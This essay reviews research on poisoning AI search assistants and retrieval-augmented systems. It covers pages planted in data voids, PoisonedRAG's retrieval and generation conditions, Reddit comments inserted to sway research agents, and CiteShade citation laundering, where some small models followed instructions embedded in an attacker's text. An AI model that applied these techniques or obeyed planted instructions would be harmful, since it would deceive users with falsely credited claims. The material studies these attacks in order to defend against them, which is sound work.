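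Yazan and colleagues suspect that participants anchored on the chatbot's answer and settled for the first page that agreed. Another possible reason is that they deliberately used the most common misleading answer in the search results as the chatbot's wrong answer. Asked which non-primates first recognised themselves in a mirror, for example, the chatbot would name Asian elephants, as many websites do, although bottlenose dolphins did so earlier. Many of the pages people opened supported the false answer, whereas those in Kim and colleagues' experiment tended to contradict it. The experiments differ in other ways too, but this difference probably matters most. It also distinguishes a laundered citation from a planted source.

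### Doubt that leads to checking, and checking that leads to doubt

A reader may open a source because they doubt the answer, or open it out of habit and only then find something wrong. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, review 18 studies and recommend measuring skepticism, verification and reliance separately. Most of the studies measured only whether people relied on the answer, so they don't show whether people doubted it first.

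In Kim and colleagues' study, people who opened a source thought the answer was less well justified than people who didn't. Their doubt could have led them to click or come from what they read. The gap was 0.25 points when Theta was right (5.04 against 5.29) and 0.79 when it was wrong (4.08 against 4.87). Prior doubt could explain the larger gap only if people had sensed which answers were wrong before clicking. They apparently hadn't, because they opened sources about equally often for right and wrong answers. So most of the extra half point probably came from reading the sources. By a crude estimate, though, that half point is only about twice its standard error, so the evidence is suggestive at best.

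Yazan and colleagues studied what prompts people to check a chatbot's answers. Of their 199 participants, 82 visited ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 for none. People who trusted chatbots more were much less likely to check, and people were more likely to check when they thought a question was hard for a chatbot. Whether the answer was wrong made no detectable difference (a coefficient of 0.02 in log-odds, p = 0.92). Pyae found no relationship between trust and checking (r = 0.01), but Pyae asked people about their habits, while Yazan and colleagues recorded what people did.

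Readers are unlikely to check the answers that need it, because an attacker can choose a false statement that sounds ordinary. In August, "Orrin Lake is open for swimming" gives nobody a reason to be suspicious. The people likely to open the source are those who open sources anyway, and they will doubt the answer only if something they find there makes them doubt it.

### Why effort may matter more than the link

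People can reasonably leave most links unopened. Suppose a swimmer thinks there is a 2% chance that the answer about the lake is wrong, and a wrong answer would mean a wasted two-hour drive. A check that was certain to catch the error would save 0.02 × 120 = 2.4 minutes on average. Checking isn't worth the time if it takes three minutes to open the county's site and find the notice, but it is if a preview shows the relevant sentence in ten seconds.

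The link itself can work against this. If a respectable link lowers the swimmer's estimate of the risk from 2% to 0.1%, a check saves only about seven seconds on average, and now even the ten-second preview isn't worth the bother. A link that reassures people without making the check much quicker could therefore reduce checking. (The sums change if the risk is a stomach infection rather than a wasted drive, but the swimmer has to think of that first.)

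Blanchard and colleagues reach a similar view from the experiments they review. Features that make checking easier, such as sources and visible inconsistencies, reduced reliance on wrong answers more dependably than general warnings did. In one study, telling medical students that ChatGPT can make mistakes had no detectable effect on whether they took its diagnostic advice. Such a warning applies equally to every answer, so it doesn't help the reader find the wrong ones.

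The most striking result comes from a setting where checking took almost no effort. Law, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots*, ran two experiments in which people rated a chatbot's claims about visitors to an online shop, from −3 (very inaccurate) to +3 (very accurate). Each experiment split 90 participants into groups that saw claims with citations, claims with the code behind them, or claims alone. A "citation" here was a panel showing the steps of the calculation, rather than a link to a web page. In the first experiment every claim was correct, and citations raised the average rating from 0.93 to 2.55. In the second, four of the ten claims were wrong. One stated that 45% of traffic from 45- to 70-year-olds came from email, when the calculation had left out the age filter. The wrong claims had an average rating of −2.17 with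 citations, 0.03 with code and 1.63 with neither.

Incorrect claims seemed much less accurate to participants when they had citations, which is the opposite of what an attacker wants. However, the panel was already open, and Law and colleagues had marked the errors in red in both the claim and the panel, so participants didn't have to choose to check the claim or look for the errors themselves. The experiment shows that people believe a correct fact-check placed in front of them. The comparison with code is perhaps more informative, because the code group also had the evidence on screen and could have worked out the errors from it, but mostly didn't. The red marking and the easier format changed together, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

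In the second experiment, participants who saw citations also rated the chatbot as less reliable overall than those who saw code did (0.77 against 1.80). A company that chose the design users rated as more reliable would have picked the one whose mistakes were harder to notice.

All nine assistants in Ouyang and Narechania's study put references inside the text, and seven showed something when the user hovered over a reference. Students hovered more than they clicked on every system, which fits the idea that they will check a source only if it takes very little time. Checking is harder on phones, where Chapekis and colleagues note that Google's summary may hide its sources until the user taps "Show more". Kim and colleagues suggest placing sources above the explanation, so that people see the sources before a fluent paragraph satisfies them. A more ambitious design would print the passage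 that the assistant relied on beside each claim. A swimmer would then see "open for swimming" next to "closed until 1 September" without opening the source.

Yazan and colleagues' experiment also suggests that people don't do their checking through the links a chatbot supplies. Those links made up only 1% of the ordinary web pages that participants visited, partly because there was a search button beside the chatbot. But searching may well be a better habit than following the supplied links, as cases where someone is lying show.

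### What a careful reader can catch

Suppose 10,000 people ask about Orrin Lake, the assistant tells all of them that it is open, and 100 of them (1%) click through to the cited source. The other 9,900 accept the answer without checking the source.

| The citation leads to | What the 100 find | Readers the source could warn | Readers it can't |
|---|---|---|---|
| An invented "Water Bulletin" | No such page | Up to 100 | At least 9,900 |
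| The county's notice, which the attacker has had credited with the false claim | "Closed until 1 September" | Up to 100 | At least 9,900 |
| The campsite's planted page | "Open since 1 July" | 0 | 10,000 |

The 100 in the second row is an upper limit. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, people who opened a source when Theta was wrong were right about 13 percentage points more often than people who didn't. If opening the county's notice helped only that much, it would protect 13 of the 100. The real number is probably higher than 13, because a short closure notice is easier to understand than three web pages about South American demographics.

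Even 100 readers who check the source can help others, because any of them can report the mismatch. If each had a 2% chance of doing so, independently of the others, the chance of at least one report would be 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. Rare checking could therefore expose a laundered citation to the operator fairly quickly if the assistant lets readers report it and someone reads the reports, but it wouldn't help the thousands who have already left for the lake.

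The 100 readers who open the planted page, however, find what the assistant told them, so they have nothing to report. They may well come away more certain than the readers who didn't open it, but this is a guess, because neither Kim and colleagues nor Law and colleagues showed anyone a source written to agree with a false answer. Better interfaces don't help with the planted page either. If previews raised the share of people who look at the source from 1% to 10%, up to 1,000 readers would catch the laundered citation, but the planted page would still fool everyone who relied on it alone, because the preview would show them the same false sentence.

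To catch a planted source, the reader has to look beyond what it says. They could notice that a campsite has bookings to protect, which the name on the link might reveal without a click, or they could look for a second source. Google's users are more likely to find one than the 1% suggests, because people also clicked ordinary results in 8% of visits to pages with a summary. Among 10,000 swimmers that would be 800 people, and some of them would probably land on the county's notice. A search could still fail if other pages repeat the false claim. Yazan and colleagues found that searching wasn't associated with better answers when the web was full of the same mistake. But the campsite's owner controls only one page, so the county's notice should still be easy to find.

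Readers who click the citation can therefore expose laundering, but not a planted source. The planted source is weaker in other ways, because the assistant has to choose it over the county's notice and the citation then carries only the campsite's name.

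## How does an attacker's own page come to be cited?

The campsite's false announcement can mislead swimmers only if an assistant finds it, relies on it instead of the county's closure notice and links to it. The citation would then correctly point to a page that makes the claim, even though the claim is false.

A search engine first has to index the attacker's page, which means visiting it and storing a searchable copy. When the assistant searches, the page has to rank high enough for its text to be among the passages returned. The software that trims those passages then has to keep the page's text, and the model has to choose it over the others when writing its answer. Finally, the model has to credit the page, which seems to be the easiest step. In *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) found that 144 of the 149 responses that used their planted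 pages also linked to them.

If each of the four steps succeeded 80% of the time, given that the previous ones had, the assistant would cite the page 0.8⁴, or about 41%, of the time. Even a plain search can miss what an attacker has planted. In *Distributed Denial of Science* (2026), AI systems doing research found a planted dataset in 84% of runs. Their queries were sometimes so broad that other results buried it, or so narrow that they excluded it. About half of all runs ended in a false conclusion with no caveat.

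Published success rates run from zero to 97%, partly because researchers often skip some of the steps.

### Two conditions and a famous 97%

Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, set out what a planted text has to do once it is in the collection that an assistant searches. Their attacker chooses a question Q and a wrong answer R, then adds a text P to the collection D. The search software turns the question and every text into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and returns the k texts most similar to the question. For a single planted text, the two conditions are:

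Retrieval: P ∈ E(Q; D ∪ {P})

Generation: LLM(Q; {P}) = R

E is the set of k texts that the search returns, so the retrieval condition is that P is among them. The generation condition is that a model given only P gives the answer R. The two can conflict, because a text that merely repeated the question would be easy to retrieve but would contain no answer.

For each targeted question, Zou and colleagues added five planted texts to a collection of 2,681,468 genuine ones, and the model gave the attacker's answer to 97% of the questions. Their attacker couldn't read the collection or query the model or the search software.

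The campsite's owner is unlikely to match this result. The researchers put their texts straight into the collection, so no search engine had to index them, and they measured answers rather than citations. They also used five texts, while the owner has only one page. According to *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), the attack works only when the retrieved texts include more planted ones than correct ones.

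*Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) later reported lower success for the same attack, probably because the models and their settings differed. Success fell further as the researchers enlarged the collection and the search returned more correct texts. *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough* (2026) tested systems with a reranker, a second model that compares each retrieved passage with the question more carefully and reorders the list. Older attacks that did well without a reranker did much worse with one, and commercial systems generally have one. A reranker isn't enough protection, however, because an attacker can design texts with it in mind.

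### Questions that almost nobody else answers

The generation condition describes a model that reads only the planted text. This nearly happens on obscure questions, though never on popular ones. Suppose an assistant has room for five passages. If only three pages already answer the question, a new page is included wherever it ranks, but if 200 do, it must outrank at least 196 of them.

Researchers who study web search call a topic with little or no reliable coverage a *data void*. Guerra and colleagues tested 56 of them on the live web. For each, they invented a harmless claim, such as that small aircraft at the 2026 Singapore Airshow are always red, and published one page about it. After 25 days, they asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about every claim in a neutral, an excited and a sceptical tone. The planted page appeared in 31% of the 504 responses, nearly always as a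 citation. One page, about green jackets as political branding at a summit in New Delhi, was cited in all nine responses about its claim.

Where the page was mattered most.

| Site | Pages | Responses | Planted page appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Established, more than six years old | 20 | 180 | 56% |
| New, with pages submitted to Google | 21 | 189 | 29% |
| New, left for search engines to discover | 15 | 135 | 0% |

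The bottom row shows what failure at indexing looks like. The other rows are harder to interpret because the established site differed from the new ones in age, incoming links and hosting.

Success also depended on the kind of claim. Claims tied to a recent event had about 3.6 times the average odds, and conspiracy theories about 0.3 times. Guerra and colleagues suggest that search engines favour fresh pages and that loaded questions make models more cautious, but they didn't test either explanation.

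The planted page appeared almost as often in responses to sceptical questions (28%) as in responses to neutral ones (31%), so asking sceptically did little to keep it out. But responses that used the planted content expressed some doubt about it more often when the question was sceptical (41%) than when it was neutral (16%).

These figures apply only to people who ask about the invented term or premise, because every test question already contained it. Guerra and colleagues assume that the attacker has planted the idea elsewhere, perhaps in a parents' forum, and that the user is now looking it up. They did not test whether a made-up supplement would appear when a parent asks which supplements are safe for children, and it would face far more competition there.

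A BBC journalist claimed an invented hot-dog-eating title, then reported that ChatGPT, Google's AI search tools and Gemini repeated the claim to users as fact, according to a quotation in the comments on Schneier's *Poisoning AI Training Data* (2026). Presumably nobody else had written about the journalist's hot-dog eating, so no page contradicted the claim. AI does draw on the same bad material as the rest of the internet, as another commenter objected, but Guerra and colleagues point out that a page of search results lets people see that the only sources are a few odd websites, whereas an assistant turns the same material into a confident paragraph. In March 2026, a televised consumer investigation did something similar for a non-existent fitness tracker, using fake expert reviews and testimonials, according to *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning* (2026).

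The county has answered the question "Is Orrin Lake open for swimming?", so it is not a data void. The owner would be more likely to succeed with a claim that only the campsite would write about, such as that its beach has a filter that keeps the water safe during the closure. The county's notice wouldn't mention a filter, so the assistant might find nothing that directly contradicts the claim.

### What makes a model prefer one page

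When several pages do compete, the model has to favour one of them. *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (2024) gave a model one paragraph for each side of a controversial yes-or-no question, in both orders, and recorded which side its answer took. The main finding was that text sways a model's answer most when it closely matches the user's question. *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models* (2024) describes this finding and supports it with its own tests. Relevance is a sensible criterion, but false statements can meet it as well as true ones.

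Asking the model doesn't help much. The paragraphs that models called convincing had little correlation with the ones that actually changed their answers.

Website owners have a commercial interest in being cited. *GEO* (2023) introduced the term *generative engine optimization* for editing a page so that AI-written answers feature it more. Changes such as adding statistics, quotations and references raised a page's visibility in answers by up to 40%, though the effect depended on the subject. However, *Query Implied Generative Engine Optimization* (2026) notes that most such research keeps the set of retrieved pages fixed. These studies measure how a page does after the search has found it.

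More recent evidence is mixed. Before their live test, Guerra and colleagues compared pages that ChatGPT retrieved or cited with pages that it passed over, using 282 difficult research questions. Pages that used correct technical terms, gave statistics or referred to other sources were retrieved and cited more often. Pages with an authoritative tone were cited less often, and pages that quoted experts were retrieved slightly less often, with no clear difference in citation. Pages with polished prose were both retrieved and cited less often. These are only correlations, and the kind of question asked may partly explain them. The pages that answer obscure factual questions are often tables and reference works, which are full of figures and rarely well written.

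Guerra and colleagues then gave 46 of their 56 planted pages five favourable features and left the features out of the other ten. The features made no detectable difference. They conclude that a twofold effect is ruled out, but this seems too strong. Only ten pages lacked the features, and success varied so much by topic that, by a rough calculation from the paper's figures, pages with the features could have had anything from a third to twice the odds of pages without them. It is safer to conclude that wording mattered less than where the page was, as one would expect when a page has few rivals.

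Wording may matter more in shopping, where there are many competitors. *E-GEO* (2025) found that a single strategy for rewriting product descriptions worked across five AI systems. When the researchers added a clause about questionable content to the system's instructions, overt manipulation hurt a description's performance, and the descriptions that did best tended to be written in ordinary prose. Such a clause could discourage pushy sales copy, but an attacker's plain statement that the lake reopened on 1 July would contain nothing pushy to penalise.

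### A concept that nobody had heard of

Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest live experiment, described in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*. They tested ten AI search tools, four mainly for English speakers (ChatGPT, Google AI, Grok and Perplexity) and six for Chinese speakers. In April 2026 they published articles on three topics through ordinary accounts on nine sites that the tools often cite, then asked the tools about those topics every day for a week. The topics were a made-up piece of space engineering called the Cactus Gravity Protocol, a made-up keyboard, and a real debate about whether AI will replace junior programmers within five years, to which they added invented statistics.

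| Topic | Tools that cited a planted article (of 10) | English-language tools (of 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Made-up concept | 8 | 4 |
| Real debate | 3 | 1 |
| Made-up keyboard | 3 | 0 |

The debate already had plenty of coverage, so its poor result fits the data void explanation. The keyboard's result is more puzzling because nobody had written about the keyboard either. Liu and colleagues say they can't isolate the cause, since the topics differed in several ways. One plausible reason is that their questions about the keyboard moved from what would suit the user to what to buy, and many existing web pages cover buying keyboards in general.

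A citation also didn't guarantee that the tool repeated the false details. From the day Grok first cited a planted article on the made-up concept, 30 of its 32 responses cited one and 17 included a distinctive invented detail. For ChatGPT, 7 of 20 responses cited one and 2 included a detail. For Perplexity, 13 of 35 cited one and none included a detail. Across all ten tools and all three topics, 17.5% of the week's 1,004 responses cited a planted article and 7.5% contained an invented detail. The 7.5% figure matters more to an attacker who wants people to believe something specific.

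A follow-up suggests that the Cactus Gravity Protocol was not a fluke, despite the failures in the table. Liu and colleagues made up ten more topics, including a soymilk stall, a theme park and a television show, and published three posts about each. For nine of the ten topics, at least one tool cited or echoed a planted post within a week. The exception was a scented storage box, whose name the tools apparently mistook for something else. This is a generous measure of success, since one response from one tool was enough, but 32% of all 2,100 responses cited a planted post. DeepSeek cited no planted posts on any of the ten topics.

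The choice of site mattered here too. For five little-known travel destinations, the researchers put one article on a site the tools often cite and a matching article on a site they rarely or never cite. The article on the often-cited site appeared first every time. In one case, the rarely cited site caught up only after 20 posts. Another 40 posts on a self-hosted blog brought no citations within a week.

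Differences in method may explain why this result doesn't match the 29% that Guerra and colleagues achieved on brand-new sites with a single page for each claim. They waited 25 days instead of seven, made sure Google knew about the pages, and used invented claims, whereas the destinations were real places with some existing coverage. A week may be too short for an unknown website.

A planted page can keep affecting answers after it is removed. Liu and colleagues deleted all their articles on the three main topics after eleven days of measurements. Four days later, Doubao, the assistant from TikTok's owner ByteDance, was still citing the made-up concept. So even if the county got the campsite's announcement taken down, assistants could keep repeating it for part of the holiday.

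### A comment on somebody else's page

An attacker can comment on a well-known website in a minute instead of spending years building one up. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, studied what a short comment could do to research agents, which are assistants that run many searches and write a long report with citations. Without posting anything online, the Cornell Tech team used software to intercept search results on their way to three open-source agents and add text to them, as if someone had commented on a page that the search had found anyway.

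They first looked for pages worth targeting. Across 176 questions in 11 groups, such as how to cancel a Comcast subscription or where to eat Mexican food near Austin, 17% to 23% of the pages the agents retrieved came from sites where users write the content, and more than half of these were from Reddit. The same pages came up repeatedly. One agent retrieved the same YouTube video for all eleven questions in a group, so an attacker wouldn't need to guess how a user would phrase the question.

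For each group of questions, they then added about 13 words promoting something fictitious to the search excerpt of the most frequently retrieved page.

| Agent | Altered page came up | Report named the fictitious item | Same, when the page came up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 61% | 31% | 51% |
| STORM | 76% | 37% | 49% |
| OmniThink | 57% | 22% | 38% |

The "38–51%" in the paper's abstract comes from the last column. The middle column is more relevant to an attacker, because a comment has no effect if the search doesn't return the page it's on. In one report, a nonexistent restaurant was described as "highly recommended", with a link to a genuine Reddit discussion of food in Austin.

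Even the middle column probably overstates the attacker's chances. Its rates apply only if the comment survives moderation, the search engine indexes it, and the roughly 25 words shown from the page include the planted ones. To remove the last condition, Zhang and colleagues also gave the agents full Reddit threads, with about 130 planted words at the end of three threads per group. Reports named the fictitious item in 18% to 31% of runs. The agents also ran on GPT-4o-mini, which is old and small by the standards of late 2026, and a stronger model might be less susceptible.

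The attack's success varied by subject. It worked well for a fictitious roadside assistance company, but a fictitious cryptocurrency got into between 0% and 30% of reports when its page came up in searches. Zhang and colleagues guess that models are more cautious about unknown cryptocurrencies. For weight-loss supplements, the attack had almost no pages to target, because hardly any user-written page came up repeatedly. On a more varied set of 460 questions from supplement forums, 10% of reports recommended or mentioned a nonexistent compound.

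The commercial agents also differ in how often they cite user-written pages, though the team couldn't attack them without posting on the real web. Such pages made up 12% of the citations from Gemini Deep Research, but only 3 of the 748 from OpenAI Deep Research. Using a different set of questions, *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026) found that Reddit alone accounted for 13% of the pages Gemini cited.

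An attacker who posts a comment benefits from the site's standing in two ways. Search engines and assistants already return to the site, so the attacker avoids the indexing and ranking problems that made the new websites fail in both live experiments. Readers also see the site's name and not the commenter's. They may suspect a commercial motive when the link goes to the campsite's own page, but they have less reason to when it goes to a busy thread about local lakes, where dozens of sincere comments surround the false one. The assistant credits the whole page even when the claim comes from a single dishonest commenter.

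That author is hard to distinguish by style. Zhang and colleagues tried three standard detectors of unnatural text, but the planted passages were more fluent than the real comments, so a filter for odd writing would have removed real comments instead. They also blocked eight user-written sites. They describe this as harming the reports, but the average quality score fell only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. They suspect that the scoring misses much of what first-hand experience contributes. This is plausible, since people often add "reddit" to a search to hear from someone who has tried the thing they are asking about.

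Reddit says it has long fought spam, bots and coordinated campaigns, and that it may ask the owners of suspicious automated accounts to prove that a person is behind them (Antipov, 2026, *Как обмануть ChatGPT короткой фразой c Reddit?*, "How to fool ChatGPT with a short phrase from Reddit"). Companies already sell Reddit posts intended to change AI answers, as 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search* reports, and *GEOHunter* (2026) maps a network of 3,755 accounts on three platforms that feed Chinese assistants. Liu and colleagues see a gap in responsibility, because moderators apply their own site's rules without considering that an assistant may later present a post as evidence, and the company that runs the assistant has no say in who may post. In their study, an average of eight of each tool's ten most-cited sites let ordinary users publish.

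## How can a false claim be credited to a source that never made it?

An assistant can repeat the false claim from the campsite's page, but the link beside the claim then names a business with bookings to protect. The owner would gain more if the assistant said that Orrin Lake was open and cited the county health department, even though the county's notice says the lake is closed. The model writes both the claim and the citation marker from everything in its context, so text on the owner's page might influence both.

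Guo built an attack called CiteShade to credit false claims to sources that never made them, and measured how often it worked on small models in a laboratory. Two years earlier, the security firm Zenity had used hidden instructions to do something similar to a commercial product, Microsoft 365 Copilot.

### One false source among three

Guo took 100 questions from each of two public collections, MultiModalQA and HotpotQA, whose questions need facts from more than one source. One question is whether the film directors Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. Each question came with three sources. Two were genuine and contained the evidence, and the attacker's text replaced the third. A language model supplied a plausible wrong answer to each question, such as the wrong actor, the wrong city or "no" instead of "yes". One of the genuine sources was the *laundering target*, the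 trusted source that the attacker wants the assistant to credit. It was always a document that a careful reader would consult, and it supported the correct answer.

At Orrin Lake, the attacker would control only the campsite's page and would try to get its false claim credited to the county's notice. The correct evidence would therefore stay in the model's context.

In the strongest version of CiteShade, a separate language model writes a short, encyclopedia-style passage that presents the false answer as fact. The attacker tries passages on the assistant until one produces the wrong answer, which took about three attempts per question. The attacker then adds a plain statement linking the false answer to the trusted source, and the finished text contains no instructions.

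### Three conditions and three rates

Guo sets out three conditions the attacker's text must meet. In the notation below, Q is the question, y* is the false answer, S_a is the attacker's source and S_b is the trusted source. The small numbers ε and ε′ are the failure rates the attacker will tolerate.

Retrieval: S_a is among the k passages that the search returns for Q

Generation: P(the answer contains y*) ≥ 1 − ε

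Citation: P(the answer cites S_b) ≥ 1 − ε′

The first two conditions come from Zou and colleagues' work on planted texts, though the generation condition is harder to meet here because the model also receives the correct evidence. The citation condition is new and can conflict with the generation condition, because the text that works best for making a model state a false claim may not be the one that works best for making it credit the claim to another source.

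The main experiments assume that retrieval has succeeded. In a separate test on a collection of about 500 documents, the search returned the encyclopedia-style passages among its top five results 97% of the time and single false sentences 26% of the time. Results from such a small collection are weak evidence of how often either would be retrieved on the open web.

For the other two conditions, Guo reports three rates. The *attack success rate* is the share of answers that contain the false answer, the *target citation rate* is the share that cite the trusted source, and the *citation laundering rate* is the share that do both. These are the results on MultiModalQA for Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the small model used as the reference.

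| What the attacker's source contained | False answer | Cited the trusted source | Both (laundering) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original text, no attack | 1% | 25% | 0% |
| Original text with its words shuffled | 1% | 29% | 0% |
| One false sentence | 48% | 24% | 6% |
| Instructions to the model | 29% | 35% | 13% |
| Full attack, no instructions | 68% | 25% | 13% |

### Changing the answer is easier than moving the credit

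A single false sentence changed almost half of the answers, and the full attack changed two thirds. But laundering did not exceed 13% in any of these tests. With 100 questions, the 95% confidence interval for that figure is about 8% to 21%.

A possible explanation is in the middle column, which shows that the model cited the trusted source in 25% of answers both with no attack and under the full attack. If false answers and citations of the trusted source had coincided by chance, laundering would have occurred in about 17% of answers (0.68 × 0.25), slightly more than the attack achieved. So the attack doesn't seem to have steered this model's citations towards the trusted source. It changed the answer, and the model sometimes cited the trusted source beside the new claim because it already cited that source in some answers.

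With the encyclopedia-style passage alone, 55% of answers were false but only 1% were laundered. The other false answers credited a different source or none at all. Adding the statement and putting the trusted source in a better position raised laundering to 13%. These changes seem to have offset a loss of credit that the false passage would otherwise have caused.

The rate would look higher on an assistant that always cites. Only 46 of the 100 answers under the full attack contained a citation, so the 13 laundered answers were 28% of the answers that had one.

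Guo also reports a stricter rate, which counts a case only if the attacker's source influenced the answer more than any other source. To measure influence, Guo removed each source in turn and recorded how much the model's probabilities for the answer shifted. The attacker's source had the most influence in 5 of the 13 laundered answers, which lowers the rate to 5%. The trusted source had the most influence in 7 of the other 8.

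In those 7 cases, the trusted source still didn't contain the false answer, although the citation was honest by Guo's strict definition. These questions take more than one step, so the model could have used the trusted source for one step and the attacker's text for the conclusion. A reader who opened the link would find no support for the conclusion whether or not the model had used the source, so the 13% is the better guide to what readers face. The 5% matters more for a defence that tries to trace an answer to its cause.

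The abstract's statement that the attacker's source drove the answer "in every measured case" is based on a different measure, which is how much less likely the *false answer* becomes when a source is removed. The published results for this measure cover 20 successes for each of five simpler attacks, not the full attack. Both findings can be true, because the attacker's text can supply the false name while the trusted source shapes the rest of the answer.

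### How position changes the credit

With no attack, the reference model cited the first source in 6% of answers, the second in 25% and the third in 20%. Guo then compared two arrangements, one with the trusted source first and the other with the trusted source second and the attacker's source last. Laundering was higher in the second arrangement, rising from 2% to 6% for the single false sentence and from 3% to 13% for the instructions.

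Changing the order also moved the attacker's source, which raised the rate of false answers from 27% to 48% for the single sentence. Among false answers, the share that credited the trusted source rose from about 7% to 13%. The threefold increase in laundering therefore came about equally from more false answers and from a greater tendency to cite the second source.

The owner of one web page doesn't control this order, and under Guo's own rules the attacker can't reorder the other sources. Yet the 13% comes from the favourable order. Guo argues that attackers can influence the order indirectly, for example by choosing which document to target, but an attacker who had to accept whatever order the search produced would probably do worse.

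Position may also matter less in larger systems. In *CITECHOICE*, Selvam and Ghosh (2026) had GPT-5.4 search the web for answers to 129 everyday questions. It cited 85% of the pages that first appeared as the top result and 43% of those that first appeared in fifth place. They then froze the searches, picked 113 pairs of pages that supported the same fact, swapped the two pages in each pair and had the model write its answer again. A higher position raised a page's chance of being cited by only 7.9 percentage points (95% interval 1.1 to 14.9), which was not significant after correction for multiple tests. In 56 further pairs the difference was exactly zero, with an interval of about five points either way. Top results probably get most of their extra citations because they are better pages.

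*Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?* (Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues, 2025) found something similar for answers rather than citations. A passage's position had little effect in realistic searches, and arranging passages to suit a model's preferences worked no better than shuffling them. The paper's explanation is that good search software also returns misleading passages near the top, so a favoured position helps them as much as the useful ones.

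Layout had a clearer effect on credit. Selvam and Ghosh rewrote one page in each pair, once as continuous prose and once with headings, lists or tables. The structured version received 0.50 more citations per answer (95% interval 0.20 to 0.84), though it wasn't clearly more likely to be cited at least once. The other page in the pair lost almost no citations. A campsite owner could use this to get more credit for their own page, but someone who wants to launder a claim needs another source to get the credit. Removing structure from the campsite's page might reduce its citations without giving them to the county.

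In the same experiment, Selvam and Ghosh had the model answer again from identical material, and 15% of its decisions on whether to cite a page changed. Guo always had the models choose the most probable next token, which hides this variation. If an assistant chooses tokens with some randomness, an attack that fails for one user could work for the next.

### How labels change the credit

The model also tends to follow a source's label, the "S1" or "S2" in front of it, and not only its content. When Guo swapped the labels so that S1 was on the attacker's text, the model cited S1 in 20% of answers and the text originally labeled S1 in 10%. Every figure from this test is a multiple of 10%, which suggests a small sample, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

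The attacker's added statement has to refer to the trusted source by its label. The attacker knows that label in advance in the laboratory, but on the open web the assistant's software assigns labels after the search, so the campsite's owner would have to guess whether the county's notice will be number 1, 2 or 5. Developers could make guessing much harder by using opaque IDs instead of numbers, as Selvam and Ghosh did in their experiment. Guo reports no test of this defense, and an attacker might instead refer to the county by name.

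Other information attached to a source can also change which source gets the credit. In *Evaluation of Attribution Bias in Generator-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, Abolghasemi, Azzopardi and colleagues (2024) gave three models a question and a list of passages, each labeled as written by a human or an AI. Only one passage contained the answer. The team then swapped the labels without changing the text.

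They scored the citations by precision, the share of cited passages that were the right one, and by recall, which here is the share of questions for which the model cited the right passage. For either score M, the bias towards human authorship is:

bias = average over questions of (M_human − M_AI)

M_human is the score when the right passage carries the human label and the others carry the AI label, and M_AI is the score with the labels reversed. The bias was positive for all three models on both datasets. Changing the labels shifted the scores by about 3 to 18 points in the main tests.

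In one comparison, every passage was human-written, but the labels varied. Llama 3's citation precision was 57.4% when the right passage was labelled as human-written and 45.7% when it was labelled as AI-written. The share of correct answers hardly changed, at 80.8% and 78.4%. This fits van Dort and Heuss's inference that citing can be a process partly separate from answering, and that separation makes laundering possible.

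Abolghasemi and colleagues warn that people could exploit this bias by adding authorship information to their documents. This would work only if the assistant passed that information to the model. The models they tested are also old: small versions of Mistral and Llama 3, and a March 2023 version of GPT-4. GPT-4 showed less bias than the other two in most comparisons, so stronger models might be less susceptible, but three models are too few to tell.

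### Are models that cite more easier to exploit?

Guo ran the same attacks on six small open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and concluded that models that cite more readily are more vulnerable, regardless of size. If so, the models most useful to readers who check sources would also be the easiest to exploit. These are the results on MultiModalQA, ordered by how often each model cited the trusted source when there was no attack.

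| Model | Cited the trusted source, no attack | Laundering, one false sentence | Laundering, full attack | Laundering, instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 1% | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 25% | 6% | 13% | 13% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 36% | 18% | 64% | 84% |
| Phi-4-mini | 41% | 19% | 27% | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 60% | 22% | 9% | 47% |
| Qwen3-4B | 65% | 33% | 30% | 32% |

The claim holds up well for the single false sentence. Laundering rises with every step down the table, and its correlation with the no-attack citation rate is 0.95 (1 would be a perfect straight line). On HotpotQA, the correlation is 0.93. Both stay at about 0.9 without Qwen2-VL-2B, which almost never cites in the standard format and so can launder very little.

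For the full attack, the strongest that uses no instructions, the correlation is only 0.30 on MultiModalQA and 0.68 on HotpotQA. With six models, a correlation must exceed about 0.81 to be significant at the 5% level. Without Qwen2-VL-2B, the only model that hardly cites, the correlations drop to −0.18 and 0.16, so nearly all the support for the claim under this attack comes from that model.

The difference makes sense if a single false sentence changes the answer but mostly doesn't affect how often the model cites each source. A model that often cites the trusted source will then often cite it beside a false answer too. The full attack does change how often models cite the trusted source, and the direction varies by model. Qwen3-8B's citations of it fell from 60% to 18%, while Gemma's rose from 36% to 69%.

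Gemma also had the highest laundering rate in the study, 84%, when the attacker's text contained explicit instructions. Its tendency to follow instructions explains this rate better than any tendency to cite. It cited the trusted source in 92% of answers because the attacker's text told it to, and some answers repeated the instruction word for word. Guo describes Gemma as the most citation-prone model, but it ranked fourth of six when there was no attack.

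Changing the prompt on the reference model gives some support for the claim without comparing different models. When the developer's instructions asked for a citation after every claim, laundering rose from 6% to 10% for the single false sentence and from 13% to 29% for the attacker's instructions. But the new prompt also told the model to report any conflict between sources and cite both. The scoring checks only whether the false answer and the citation appear in the same response, so it could count an honest report of a conflict as laundering. Guo read 22 of the flagged answers and found that all of them asserted the false answer and credited it to the trusted source, so this is less of a concern for the study as a whole.

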